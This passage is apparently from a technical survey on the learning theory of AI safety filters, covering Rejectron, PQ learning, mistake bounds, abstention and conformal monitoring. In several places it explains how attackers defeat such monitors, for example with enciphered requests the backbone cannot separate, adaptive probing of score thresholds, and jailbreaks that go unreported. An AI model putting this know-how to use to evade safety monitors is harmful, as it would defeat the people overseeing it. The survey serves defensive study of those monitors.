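Goldwasser and colleagues call the general version of this goal PQ learning. The learner receives a labelled sample from $P$ and an unlabelled sample from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $A$ of inputs that it is willing to answer. For any $P$, any $Q$ and any true rule in $H$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\,x \notin A\,] \;+\; \Pr_{x \sim Q}[\,x \in A \text{ and } h(x) \neq y(x)\,] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

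with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the share of ordinary inputs that the filter rejects. The second is the share of the attackers' inputs that it answers wrongly. This share is out of all their inputs, including the rejected ones. A filter could reject 99% of attack prompts, get every one of the remaining 1% wrong, and still score 1% on this term.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

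1. Train a classifier $h$ from $H$ that makes no errors on the labelled sample.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled incoming inputs, and set $A$ to include everything.
3. Search $H$ for a rival $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every labelled example and disagrees with it on as many as possible of the batch inputs still in $A$.
4. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, remove from $A$ every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and go back to step 3.
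5. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ inside $A$.

The error guarantee follows from the stopping condition. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the labelled sample, so it is one of the possible rivals. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch inside $A$, the true rule would disagree with $h$ that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. This holds for every batch, including one an attacker wrote after studying $h$.

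The limit on ordinary rejections comes from another Occam argument. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The rejected region therefore has a short description, consisting of $h$ and the rivals. It contains none of the labelled examples, because every rival agrees with $h$ on all of them. A region that has a short description and contains none of 10,000 draws from $P$ is unlikely to contain many future draws.

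Step 3 only needs a program that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a labelled dataset. The company gives this program each labelled example $n+1$ times with its usual label, and each remaining batch input once with the opposite of $h$'s label. Because of the repetition, one disagreement on the labelled sample adds more errors than disagreeing with $h$ on the whole batch could remove. For 10,000 labelled prompts this dataset has about 100 million entries, although a program that accepts weights doesn't need the copies.

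### A filter that checks 10,000 incoming prompts

Suppose some 200-bit rule set labels every prompt correctly. The company has 10,000 labelled prompts and runs Rejectron with $\varepsilon = 10\%$ on a day's batch of 10,000 incoming prompts. The algorithm stops after at most nine rounds, so $h$ and the rivals together take at most 2,000 bits. The calculation that gave a certificate of 13.9% for a 2,000-bit rule set with no training errors also applies here.

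The company is therefore guaranteed that at most 1,000 of the 10,000 incoming prompts receive a wrong verdict, whoever wrote them. It also has 95% confidence that the filter rejects at most 13.9% of ordinary prompts. The actual rejection rate may be much lower, and the company can measure it on held-out traffic.

The first guarantee can hold even if every attack gets through. If attackers send 2% of the traffic, the batch contains only 200 attack prompts, fewer than the 1,000 errors allowed. To allow at most 20 misses, the company would need $\varepsilon = 0.2\%$. The algorithm might then run for 499 rounds, and the rejected region could take 100,000 bits to describe. Keeping the limit on ordinary rejections at 5% would then require about 1.4 million labelled prompts.

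Neither promise limits the share of the attackers' prompts that the filter rejects, and no absolute limit is possible. If attackers switch to a cipher that never appears in $P$, the sample may not determine any of the labels, in which case the only safe response is to reject everything they send. The total variation inequality gives a relative limit, because the share rejected under $Q$ exceeds the share rejected under $P$ by at most $|P - Q|_{\mathrm{TV}}$. If attackers now send 2% of the traffic and the rest is unchanged, the filter rejects at most 15.9% overall.

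Ordinary users can also send unfamiliar prompts. If a chatbot becomes available in a new country, $Q$ may contain a language that the sample lacks, and the filter may reject everyone who writes in it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention can harm some groups more than others, and that it gives developers an excuse not to collect representative data.

The total variation limit can be far too pessimistic. Suppose ordinary traffic consists of 100 equally common kinds of prompt, and new traffic consists equally of nine of these kinds and one new kind. The total variation distance is 0.91, but rejecting the new kind means rejecting only 10% of the new traffic. A company that knew $P$ and $Q$ could reject exactly the prompts that had become far more common. It can't learn both distributions from samples, because even determining whether two distributions are identical or have no overlap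 takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ samples, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs. Rejectron avoids this problem by looking only for differences that some pair of hypotheses in $H$ can express.

### The price of an unknown attack

For a class of VC dimension $d$, with $n$ labelled examples and $n$ incoming inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron can keep both the share of wrong answers and the share of ordinary rejections below

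$$\sqrt{\frac{2d \log_2 (2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2 (1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this limit is 16.9%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled prompts and as many incoming ones. In ordinary learning from $P$ alone, the error rate on a realisable problem falls as $d/n$, which is much faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

They also prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in PQ learning. In a version of their construction with $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, ordinary traffic consists of 80,000 equally common prompts. Attackers use only 894 of these, and the learner knows which ones. Ten of the 894 are harmful. The labelled sample contains about 105 of the 894, which leaves 789 unlabelled, with about nine harmful ones among them. The learner has three options for the 789:

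- It can reject them all, which rejects 1.0% of ordinary traffic.
- It can call them all acceptable, and then about 1.0% of its answers to the attackers are wrong.
- It can call them all harmful, and then it is wrong on about 87% of what the attackers send.

A learner that faced only ordinary traffic could label all of it acceptable and be wrong on 0.01%. More unlabelled prompts wouldn't help, since the learner already knows $Q$.

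### When no rule is perfect

These guarantees depend heavily on the existence of a perfect rule. Suppose ten kinds of prompt each make up 1% of ordinary traffic. Annotators labelled all ten acceptable but were wrong about one, and nothing in the data shows which. Attackers then send the ten kinds equally often. For each kind the filter rejects, it loses 1% of ordinary traffic. Each kind it accepts has a one-in-ten chance of being the harmful one, which makes up 10% of the attackers' prompts, so on average it wrongly accepts 1% of those prompts. The rejected share of ordinary traffic and the average share of attackers' prompts wrongly accepted therefore add up to 10% whatever the filter does, although the labels were wrong for only 1% of ordinary traffic.

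Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$ under both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% for $\eta = 2\%$. Their guarantee for Rejectron is much weaker. For the same $\eta$, it allows wrong answers on up to 44% of the attackers' prompts and rejection of up to 80% of ordinary ones, even with unlimited data. Lowering the rejection bound to 10% would require an $\eta$ of about 0.03%, and human annotators of harmful content disagree with one another far more often than that.

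Random annotation errors are easier to handle in principle, because the company can use extra labelled data to correct the labels before it runs Rejectron. But the number of extra labels grows like $d n^2$. For $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is a billion, not counting the factors for confidence and noise level.

The simpler scheme of answering only where all hypotheses agree has a similar difficulty. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the scheme to problems where no hypothesis is perfect. The paper shows that a classifier can match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers, and that under certain conditions the share it rejects shrinks as the training sample grows. But the classifier still makes that hypothesis's mistakes on the inputs it answers, and an attacker can look for them.

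Balcan and colleagues let the filter classify an input only if all hypotheses with a training error of at most some tolerance $\nu$ agree on it, which can make the filter abstain often. Suppose the tolerance is 2% and the best rule set has a training error of 1%. Adding an exception that reverses the verdict on another 1% of the sample keeps the rule set within the tolerance. If the class can express such exceptions, the filter has to abstain on every kind of prompt that makes up less than 1% of the sample, and most jailbreaks are probably that rare.

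### An experiment with repeated letters

Goldwasser and colleagues simulated an attacker who repeats misclassified letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of the test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, with the brightness of a single pixel changed slightly in each copy.

SelectiveNet, then a leading method for abstention, sets its rejection rule without using the test set. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% under attack. Half the test set was ordinary, so the average over the whole set couldn't be as high as 76.8%, which is probably the error rate on the attacked copies alone.

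The researchers' own method was a simplified variant of Rejectron. They trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected images that clearly looked like test images. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the attacked test set and rejected few ordinary letters. It also worked when they replaced the copies with upper-case letters. SelectiveNet handled that change well too, with an error rate of 0.8%.

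The attack was crude because eight images made up half of the test set, and a classifier could easily learn to recognise them. It resembles a spammer sending thousands of copies, not an attacker writing each prompt afresh. The one-round variant also lacks the full algorithm's guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that new inputs can cluster so close to training examples that a simple classifier can't separate the two groups, which is why the full algorithm compares hypotheses over several rounds.

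### Running it in front of a chatbot

Rejectron decides what to reject after it has seen a whole batch, while a chatbot has to reply within seconds. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could run its detector daily and take down offensive images afterwards. That works for images that stay on the platform, but a chatbot company can't take back instructions a user has already read. The company could apply the set $A$ from yesterday's batch to today's prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers future draws from $Q$, with twice the error limit, but only if attackers haven't changed $Q$ overnight.

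The guarantee also limits only the share of a batch that the filter gets wrong. This makes it useful against spam, where harm grows with volume, but less useful for a filter meant to stop help with weapons, where a single working jailbreak may be enough to cause serious harm. One jailbreak in a batch of 10,000 is an error share of 0.01%, far below any $\varepsilon$ in the examples, so the guarantee allows it.

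The class must contain a rule that is also correct on the attackers' inputs, and the backbone makes this doubtful. If the backbone produces the same outputs for an enciphered weapon request as for some harmless prompt, no rule in the class can separate the two. Rejectron therefore cannot find a rival that does, and the filter passes the request whenever it passes the harmless prompt. In the theorem for imperfect rules, the error limit includes twice the best rule's error rate under $Q$. An attacker who has found such a weakness can raise that rate to 100%.

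Finally, the proof assumes a program that always finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors. For many simple classes, such as rules that flag a prompt if any feature on a list is present, this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Training a neural network finds a good hypothesis, but not necessarily the best one. If the program misses a rival in step 3, Rejectron stops too early and the filter may make more errors than the guarantee allows, without any sign of the failure. The limit on ordinary rejections is safer, because the company can check that each rival the program did find agrees with $h$ on the labelled sample.

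### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade avoid the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by changing the learner's objective. An error incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention incurs a smaller loss $\alpha$, for example the relative cost of a human review. The learner chooses its abstentions to minimise the largest total loss it could incur if any rule that fits the labelled sample might be the true one. It doesn't need to know $P$ or $Q$.

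If an attacker replaces a share $s$ of a batch of ordinary inputs, the average cost is at most

$$\alpha s + \frac{2d \log_2 (2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner pays roughly what it would have paid if someone had told it which inputs the attacker had replaced. With $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s = 2\%$, the limit at 95% confidence is 3.1%, whereas Rejectron's limits were 16.9% each.

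The improvement comes partly from dropping the separate guarantee about rejections under $P$. A loss of 3.1% could mean 310 errors in a batch of 10,000, again enough to include all 200 attack prompts, or it could mean 3,100 abstentions and no errors. The company must also choose a single value of $\alpha$, although missing a request for help with a weapon is presumably much worse than missing an insult.

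### Efficient algorithms for special cases

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) replace the exact optimiser with algorithms with known running times. They note that PQ learning for every possible $P$ is as hard as another learning problem that researchers believe takes exponential time even for linear classifiers. They therefore restrict $P$, for example to features that follow a bell curve or are independent coin flips, but still allow any $Q$.

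The main tool is an algorithm that removes outliers from the incoming batch of inputs. It looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the batch than it would be under $P$. Such a polynomial must be very large on some inputs that are rare in ordinary traffic. The algorithm finds a region where nearly all the inputs are outliers, rejects that region, and repeats until no such polynomial is left. A standard learning method based on polynomials then works on the remaining inputs.

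For decision trees of size $s$ over $d$ yes/no features, the running time is $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$. For linear classifiers with noisy labels, it is about $d^{1/\varepsilon^4}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so even $\varepsilon = 10\%$ gives an exponent of 10,000. The restrictions on $P$ also don't fit prompts well, because the answers to questions such as "Does it mention a toxic substance?" and "Does it mention a laboratory?" are not independent.

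Goel and colleagues also improve a cruder form of abstention, in which the learner rejects the whole batch if it detects a shift. Earlier algorithms could reject a batch because of a tiny change, so an attacker could have shut down a chatbot by sending a few strange prompts. The new versions are tolerant, meaning they accept any batch whose total variation distance from $P$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$. An attacker who controls a larger share of the traffic can still cause a shutdown.

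### Stopping partway through a sequence

Attackers can also spread a request over many turns of a conversation. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, though for a different application. Its learner imitates an expert, such as a driver, and must stop when conditions differ too much from its training data. The learner has labelled demonstrations from the training environment and recordings from the new one that show the situations the expert met but not the expert's actions.

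One could run Rejectron separately at each of $T$ steps, but the data needed then grows with $T^2$, a factor of 2,500 for a sequence of 50 steps. SeqRejectron instead follows one policy and compares it with a small group of validators, other policies that also fit the demonstrations. It stops at the first step where any validator disagrees with the policy it is following.

About $1/\rho$ validators are enough to miss at most a fraction $\rho$ of the necessary stops, however long the sequences are. Suppose we draw $K$ validators and one more policy at random from the same pool. All $K+1$ are interchangeable, so the chance that the extra policy disagrees before any validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$. A result from game theory then shows how to choose validators so that this bound holds on average against every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. If policies are deterministic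 and the total loss from mistakes in a sequence is bounded, the data needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. Randomised policies need more data, at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations.

A conversation filter could work the same way, ending a chat at the first turn where two rules that fit the labelled conversations disagree. But the theorem assumes that the recordings, made with the expert in control, come from the same new environment as the future sequences. An attacker's next message depends on how the chatbot answered the last one, and the attacker can change tactics after each chat the filter ends.

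## What can be guaranteed if the classifier is corrected after each failure?

If a filter learns from its mistakes, there can be a limit on how many it makes, even when an attacker chooses every prompt. In this setting, called online learning, prompts arrive one at a time, and the filter labels each one and then learns the correct label before the next arrives. The attacker may study the filter and its whole history before choosing a prompt. There is no distribution $P$, and each prompt is first a test and then a training example. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) gives spam filtering as an example, because spammers adapt to the filter.

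A guarantee still requires an assumption that connects the labels of past prompts to those of future ones. Without one, an attacker who also controlled the labels could send the same prompt repeatedly and declare every answer wrong. The simplest such assumption is realisability, which means that one fixed rule in $H$ correctly labels every prompt, including the attacker's.

### A vote that makes at most k mistakes

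Shalev-Shwartz proves that a majority vote called the Halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2 |H|$ mistakes. The proof also works with the unequal weights of the Occam bound, which give the following algorithm.

1. Give each rule $h$ of $k(h)$ bits the weight $2^{-k(h)}$, so that the weights add up to at most 1.
2. For each prompt, add up the weights of the rules that call it harmful and of those that call it acceptable, and give the verdict with the larger total.
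3. After a mistake, discard every rule that voted for the wrong verdict.

The rules discarded after a mistake hold at least half of the remaining weight. After $M$ mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most $2^{-M}$. The algorithm never discards the perfect rule, so if that rule takes $k$ bits, the remaining weight is at least $2^{-k}$. Therefore

$$2^{-k} \le 2^{-M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le k.$$

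If some 200-bit rule set is always right, the vote makes at most 200 mistakes against any attacker, however many prompts arrive. This total includes both misses and false alarms. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so an attacker could cause 199 of them this week and the last one ten years from now.

The company can lower the limit of 200 mistakes in advance by discarding every rule that conflicts with its 10,000 labelled prompts. If the remaining rules have total weight $W$, the vote makes at most $k + \log_2 W$ further mistakes. For example, if $W = 2^{-150}$, the limit is 50.

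### Why the shortest rule gives no such protection

The company might prefer to deploy the shortest rule that fits all the labels so far and replace it after each mistake. This can fail badly. Suppose licence numbers are 20 bits long, exactly one of them entitles a customer to ask about explosives, and the filter has to learn which one from labelled prompts. Each candidate rule allows requests that quote one particular number and blocks all other requests, so there are 1,048,576 candidates of equal length.

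An attacker who can read the deployed rule quotes the number it allows. The request gets through, and the company learns this was a mistake and deploys another candidate rule. The attacker quotes the new number. This can continue for 1,048,575 misses, until only the correct rule is left.

The vote makes at most one mistake here. All but one of the remaining candidate rules vote to block a request, whatever number it quotes. The only possible mistake is to block the real licence holder, and that mistake identifies the correct rule.

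In general, if the right rule takes $k$ bits to describe, deploying the shortest rule that fits can lead to as many as $2^k - 1$ mistakes, because up to that many wrong rules may be at least as short. For 200 bits, that is about $10^{60}$ mistakes. A short description guarantees few mistakes only when the classifier predicts by a vote among the rules. The vote may not match any single rule in the class, and Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) note in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors* that using predictors outside the class often avoids barriers to learning.

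Instead of taking a vote, the filter can secretly pick a rule at random. In the lecture notes *Online Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz (2011) analyses a learner that draws a fresh rule for each prompt from those that fit the labels so far. It makes at most $\ln |H|$ mistakes on average, which becomes $k \ln 2$ with the weights above, or 139 for a 200-bit rule set. But the attacker must not know which rule the filter has drawn. The learner also needs the correct label of every prompt, whereas the vote needs corrections only after mistakes.

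### The cost of counting votes

The vote for a 200-bit rule set may include about $10^{60}$ rules, too many for any computer to count one by one. Drawing a random rule that fits doesn't avoid the problem, because this can be much harder than finding any one rule that fits, as Shalev-Shwartz notes.

A vote among 1,000 policy wordings is feasible but takes a lot of compute, since the backbone has to classify each prompt once per wording. If one of the wordings were always right, the vote would make at most nine mistakes.

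Some classes of rules have shortcuts for taking the vote. For linear classifiers, the rules that fit the labels form a region, and the vote compares the volumes of the two parts that predict different labels. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that computing these volumes exactly is intractable in general, but a randomised algorithm can estimate them in reasonable time.

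### Why a threshold can fail forever

The bound $\log_2 |H|$ applies only to finite classes. For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension is the exact number of mistakes an attacker can force.

The attacker's plan forms a tree of texts. The attacker submits the text at the root and declares the filter's answer wrong, whatever it is. Each of the two possible labels leads to a different next text, and so on for $M$ rounds. The plan works if, for every path through the tree, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

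No filter can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, and one algorithm never makes more than that. For each prompt, it chooses the label that would leave a set of rules with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one. If neither label lowered it, joining the two remaining trees under the current prompt would give a deeper tree than the class allows.

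The dimension is at most $\log_2 |H|$ and can be much smaller. For the licence rules it is 1, although $\log_2 |H|$ is 20.

It can also be infinite for a very simple class. Suppose a backbone gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and a prompt is harmful if its score is above some unknown threshold. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold makes the lower of two scores harmful and the higher one acceptable. But the attacker can proceed like this:

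- The first prompt scores 0.5. If the filter calls it harmful, the correct label is "acceptable", so the threshold is at least 0.5.
- The next prompt scores 0.75. If the filter calls it acceptable, the correct label is "harmful", so the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.75.
- The next prompt scores 0.625, and so on.

The filter can be wrong about every adversarially chosen prompt, even though some threshold always fits the labels. A filter that fits all earlier labels can be wrong about the $t$-th prompt only if that prompt's score is closer to the correct threshold than any earlier score on the same side. If the prompts are random, the chance of this is at most $2/t$, so the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 prompts is less than 20.

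Rounding the scores restores a finite limit on mistakes. With 65,536 possible thresholds, the vote makes at most 16. A real model's scores also have finite precision, but for a whole network the same reasoning gives a limit too large to be useful. The largest Qwen3Guard model takes about 128 billion bits to store, so its limit would be about 128 billion mistakes.

### When every rule makes mistakes

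One wrong label is enough to make the Halving algorithm permanently discard the best rule. There may also be no perfect rule. Lamb and colleagues' 80-bit adapters, for example, were wrong on 13% to 28% of test examples, so a limit of 80 mistakes would not apply to them.

The remedy is to reduce a rule's weight after each error instead of discarding the rule. For each prompt, the filter draws a rule at random, with probability proportional to its current weight. It then multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, for some small $\eta$.

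The standard measure of success is regret, which is the number of mistakes the filter makes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the filter is wrong on prompt $t$, and let $Z_t$ be the total weight before it. By an inequality of Hoeffding's, $\ln (Z_{t+1}/Z_t) \le -\eta p_t + \eta^2/8$. If a rule starts with weight $w$ and makes $m$ mistakes, it ends with weight $w e^{-\eta m}$, and the total can't be less than that. Adding up over $T$ prompts gives

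$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \;\le\; m + \frac{\ln(1/w)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With equal weights and the best choice of $\eta$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, T \ln |H|}$. (The value of $\eta$ in Shalev-Shwartz's lecture notes is half the best one, which makes the limit about 25% higher.)

For 1,000 policy wordings and 10,000 prompts, the regret is at most 186, so if the best wording makes 100 mistakes, the filter makes at most 286 on average. For 200-bit rule sets with the Occam weights, the regret is at most 833, or 8.3 extra mistakes per 100 prompts. This is almost the same as the gap in the Occam bound for a sample of 10,000, but the regret bound doesn't require the prompts to come from any distribution.

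The guarantee depends on the random draw. If the only rules are "block everything" and "pass everything", an adversary who controls the labels can make any predictable filter wrong every time, while the better of the two rules is wrong at most half the time. The guarantee therefore holds only if the adversary chooses each prompt and label without knowing the filter's draw.

Low regret also doesn't mean few mistakes, as Shalev-Shwartz stresses. If attackers write in a cipher that the backbone can't decode, all 1,000 wordings may pass every request. The filter then has no regret, because the best wording makes as many mistakes as the filter does.

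### Saying "I don't know"

A filter that can abstain can send an input for review instead of risking a mistake. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must never be wrong but may answer "I don't know", after which they learn the correct label. The aim is to limit how many times they give that answer on any sequence of inputs.

Their simplest method answers only when all the rules that fit the labels so far agree. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so there are at most $|H| - 1$ of them. In one of their examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. If it instead always predicted by majority vote among the remaining rules, it would make at most eight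 mistakes.

The difference can be far larger. Some rules require every feature on a list to be present, where the list is drawn from $n$ features. Li, Littman and Walsh note that for these rules, a learner allowed to guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. In the licence example, an attacker can quote a new number in each request, and the company may have to review more than a million requests.

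Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues start with a learner that may make one mistake. On each input, it follows the majority of the remaining rules if fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ are in the minority, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules, so there are at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ such abstentions. A mistake leaves fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules, and the learner can then use the method that is never wrong. In total, it abstains at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$ times.

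They compare this to the puzzle of using two eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Breaking an egg corresponds to making a mistake, and each extra egg allows bigger steps. With $m$ mistakes allowed, the learner abstains at most $(m+1)\,|H|^{1/(m+1)}$ times. The table gives this bound for a class of $2^{200}$ rules, with the Halving bound in the last row.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of abstentions |
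|---|---|
| 0 | about $10^{60}$ |
| 9 | 10.5 million |
| 19 | 20,480 |
| 39 | 1,280 |
| 99 | 400 |
| 200 | 0 |

Counting the rules on each side is as impractical here as for the vote. But Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for one class, in which a prompt is harmful if it has any feature on an unknown list. If there are 256 possible features, the filter records whether each one is known to be harmful, known to be harmless, or undecided.

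- If the prompt has a feature known to be harmful, the filter blocks it.
- If all the prompt's features are known to be harmless, the filter passes it.
- If neither applies and exactly one feature is undecided, the filter abstains, and the correct label settles that feature.
- If neither applies and two or more are undecided, the filter blocks the prompt. If this was a mistake, all of those features are harmless.

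Each mistake settles at least two features and each abstention settles one. The filter therefore makes at most 128 mistakes, and $M$ mistakes leave room for at most $256 - 2M$ abstentions. More importantly for safety, every mistake is a false alarm. The filter passes a prompt only when the prompt is certain to be harmless, so no attacker can get a harmful one through.

This guarantee is strong, but few safety policies have the form it requires. For example, naming a toxic substance doesn't by itself make a prompt harmful. The guarantee also assumes that the filter detects every feature correctly.

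### Attacks mixed into ordinary traffic

Most of a company's traffic doesn't come from attackers. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses this to avoid the worst case. In its model, ordinary prompts arrive at random from $P$, and an attacker may insert any number of others at any time. The filter is never given information about which prompts were inserted. It is penalised for every mistake and for abstaining on ordinary prompts, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

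The threshold example shows how this helps if the filter knows $P$. The threshold lies in some interval of scores that the labels haven't settled. While more than one in 10,000 ordinary prompts scores in this interval, the filter answers with the label that, if correct, would leave the larger share of ordinary traffic unsettled. Each mistake then at least halves the unsettled share. Once the share is one in 10,000 or less, the filter abstains throughout the interval. Over 10,000 prompts, it makes at most 14 mistakes and abstains on at most one ordinary prompt on average. The attacker who could fool a filter forever can cause no more than these 14 mistakes, although it can still make the filter abstain.

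For general classes of VC dimension $d$, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the total error is at most of order $d^2 \log T$. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in their proofs and extends the approach to noisy labels, but only for thresholds.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve the limit on mistakes to order $d \log T$. Their proof resembles the Halving proof, but it replaces the total weight of the remaining rules $V$ with

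$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \beta^j \rho_j(V),$$

where $\rho_j(V)$ is the probability that $V$ can label $j$ random ordinary prompts in every possible way. The filter abstains if this quantity would remain large under both labels, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves it larger. It starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$, never falls below 1, and shrinks by at least a quarter after each mistake. The filter therefore makes at most $d \ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes. On average, it abstains on at most $2T/\beta$ ordinary prompts.

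With $d = 10$ and $T = \beta = 10{,}000$, the limits are 320 mistakes and two abstentions on ordinary prompts. Setting $\beta = 100$ lowers the limit on mistakes to 160 but raises the limit on abstentions to 200.

The filter does worse if it doesn't know $P$, because past traffic may contain many attacks. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that a total error of order $\sqrt{T}$ is then unavoidable for some classes, even with VC dimension 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, with total error growing roughly like $T^{3/4}$. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to order $\sqrt{dT}$ and proved that no method can do better in general. For $d = 10$ and a million prompts, that is about 3,200 errors, ignoring constant factors, compared with a limit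 of 480 mistakes and two abstentions when $P$ is known.

These general guarantees for an unknown $P$ also require the attacker to fix all inserted prompts in advance. Blanchard and colleagues have results for attackers who react to the filter when the class has extra structure, as linear classifiers do. But with $p$ features, their limits include a term of order $p^5 \log^5 T$. For ten features and a million prompts, this term is about 50 billion, again ignoring constants, which is far more than the number of prompts, so the limit is uninformative at that scale.

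### Learning labels only on request

A moderation company doesn't usually learn the correct label of every prompt. Yu and Blanchard, as well as Blanchard and colleagues, consider a version of their problem in which the filter sees the label only when it makes a prediction. Companies are more often in the opposite position, where they get a label if the filter sends a prompt to a human reviewer, but nobody may ever check a prompt that the filter passes.

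*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) studies this situation. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible labels, which is larger when the classifier is less certain. The paper's method includes every label whose probability is within some margin of the highest probability. If a monitor gives "safe" a probability of 0.5 and "weapons" 0.35, a margin of 0.2 includes both.

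Coverage is the share of prompts for which the monitor's set of labels includes the correct one. A monitor can reach 100% coverage by always listing every label, so the sets should also be small.

For each prompt, the method either issues a set or, with a small fixed probability, asks for the correct label instead. From that label it can work out how every possible margin would have done. It then adjusts the weights of the margins, much as the regret algorithm adjusts the weights of rules. For a stream of $T$ prompts and a choice of $|M|$ margins, the expected coverage is at least

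$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|} + 1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that favours coverage over small sets.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a dataset of ordinary prompts and adversarially rewritten ones. The monitor had to label each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its base classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, which was fine-tuned only on ordinary prompts. The classifier was 78.5% accurate on ordinary prompts and 59.1% accurate on rewritten ones.

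On the 6,404 rewritten prompts, with $\beta = 0.75$ and 64 margins, coverage was 72.1% and the sets contained three labels on average. With eight margins, coverage was 77.6%, but the sets contained almost six labels. The method used the correct label for about 5% of prompts and did almost as well as an established method that uses every label.

Coverage stayed above its bound, but the bound was low. The formula guarantees only 48% for the 72.1% result. Even with $\beta = 1$, which removes any preference for small sets, it guarantees at most 73% for a stream of this length. A 95% guarantee would require about a million prompts.

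It isn't obvious how a filter should use these sets. If it blocks a prompt whenever the set includes a risk, it will block every harmful prompt whose set contains the correct label. But it will also block many safe prompts, because any set with two or more labels includes at least one risk. Coverage, like an error rate, is an average over all prompts, so it can stay high even if the monitor is wrong about every attack.

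The theorem allows the attacker to know the classifier and the algorithm, but requires the whole stream to be fixed in advance. In the experiment, the rewritten prompts came from an existing dataset, and nobody revised them after seeing the monitor's output.

### Patching a deployed filter

Companies can correct a filter only after failures they know about. A user whose harmless prompt was blocked may complain, but someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon has a strong reason not to report it. The Halving bound therefore limits the number of corrections, not the total number of mistakes. If the company had an independent 1% chance of noticing each mistake, 200 corrections would allow 20,000 mistakes on average. Attackers can increase the number of mistakes further by choosing requests that are unlikely to be noticed.

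Delayed correction has a similar effect. The theory assumes that the filter is updated before the next prompt arrives. If a patch takes three days and attackers send a working jailbreak 1,000 times a day, one failure in the proof corresponds to 3,000 in practice. A company that wants to limit the harm therefore needs to detect and patch jailbreaks quickly, even if its filter has a finite mistake bound.

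The type of patch matters as much as its speed. A blocklist stops only the exact prompts reported. Retraining a guard model on all the jailbreaks reported so far should generalise better, but it still produces a single classifier that fits the past labels, like the shortest rule in the licence example, so the Halving bound doesn't apply. The bound holds only if each correction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining candidates.

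A patch can prevent more failures if it covers a whole style of attack instead of only the reported prompt. If all attacks came from 20 known styles, and each patch stopped one style completely without reopening another, 20 patches would be enough. A patch that stopped only one of 400 versions of a prompt would leave attackers the other 399. However, a patch for a whole style may block harmless prompts that resemble it, and attackers can still invent new styles.

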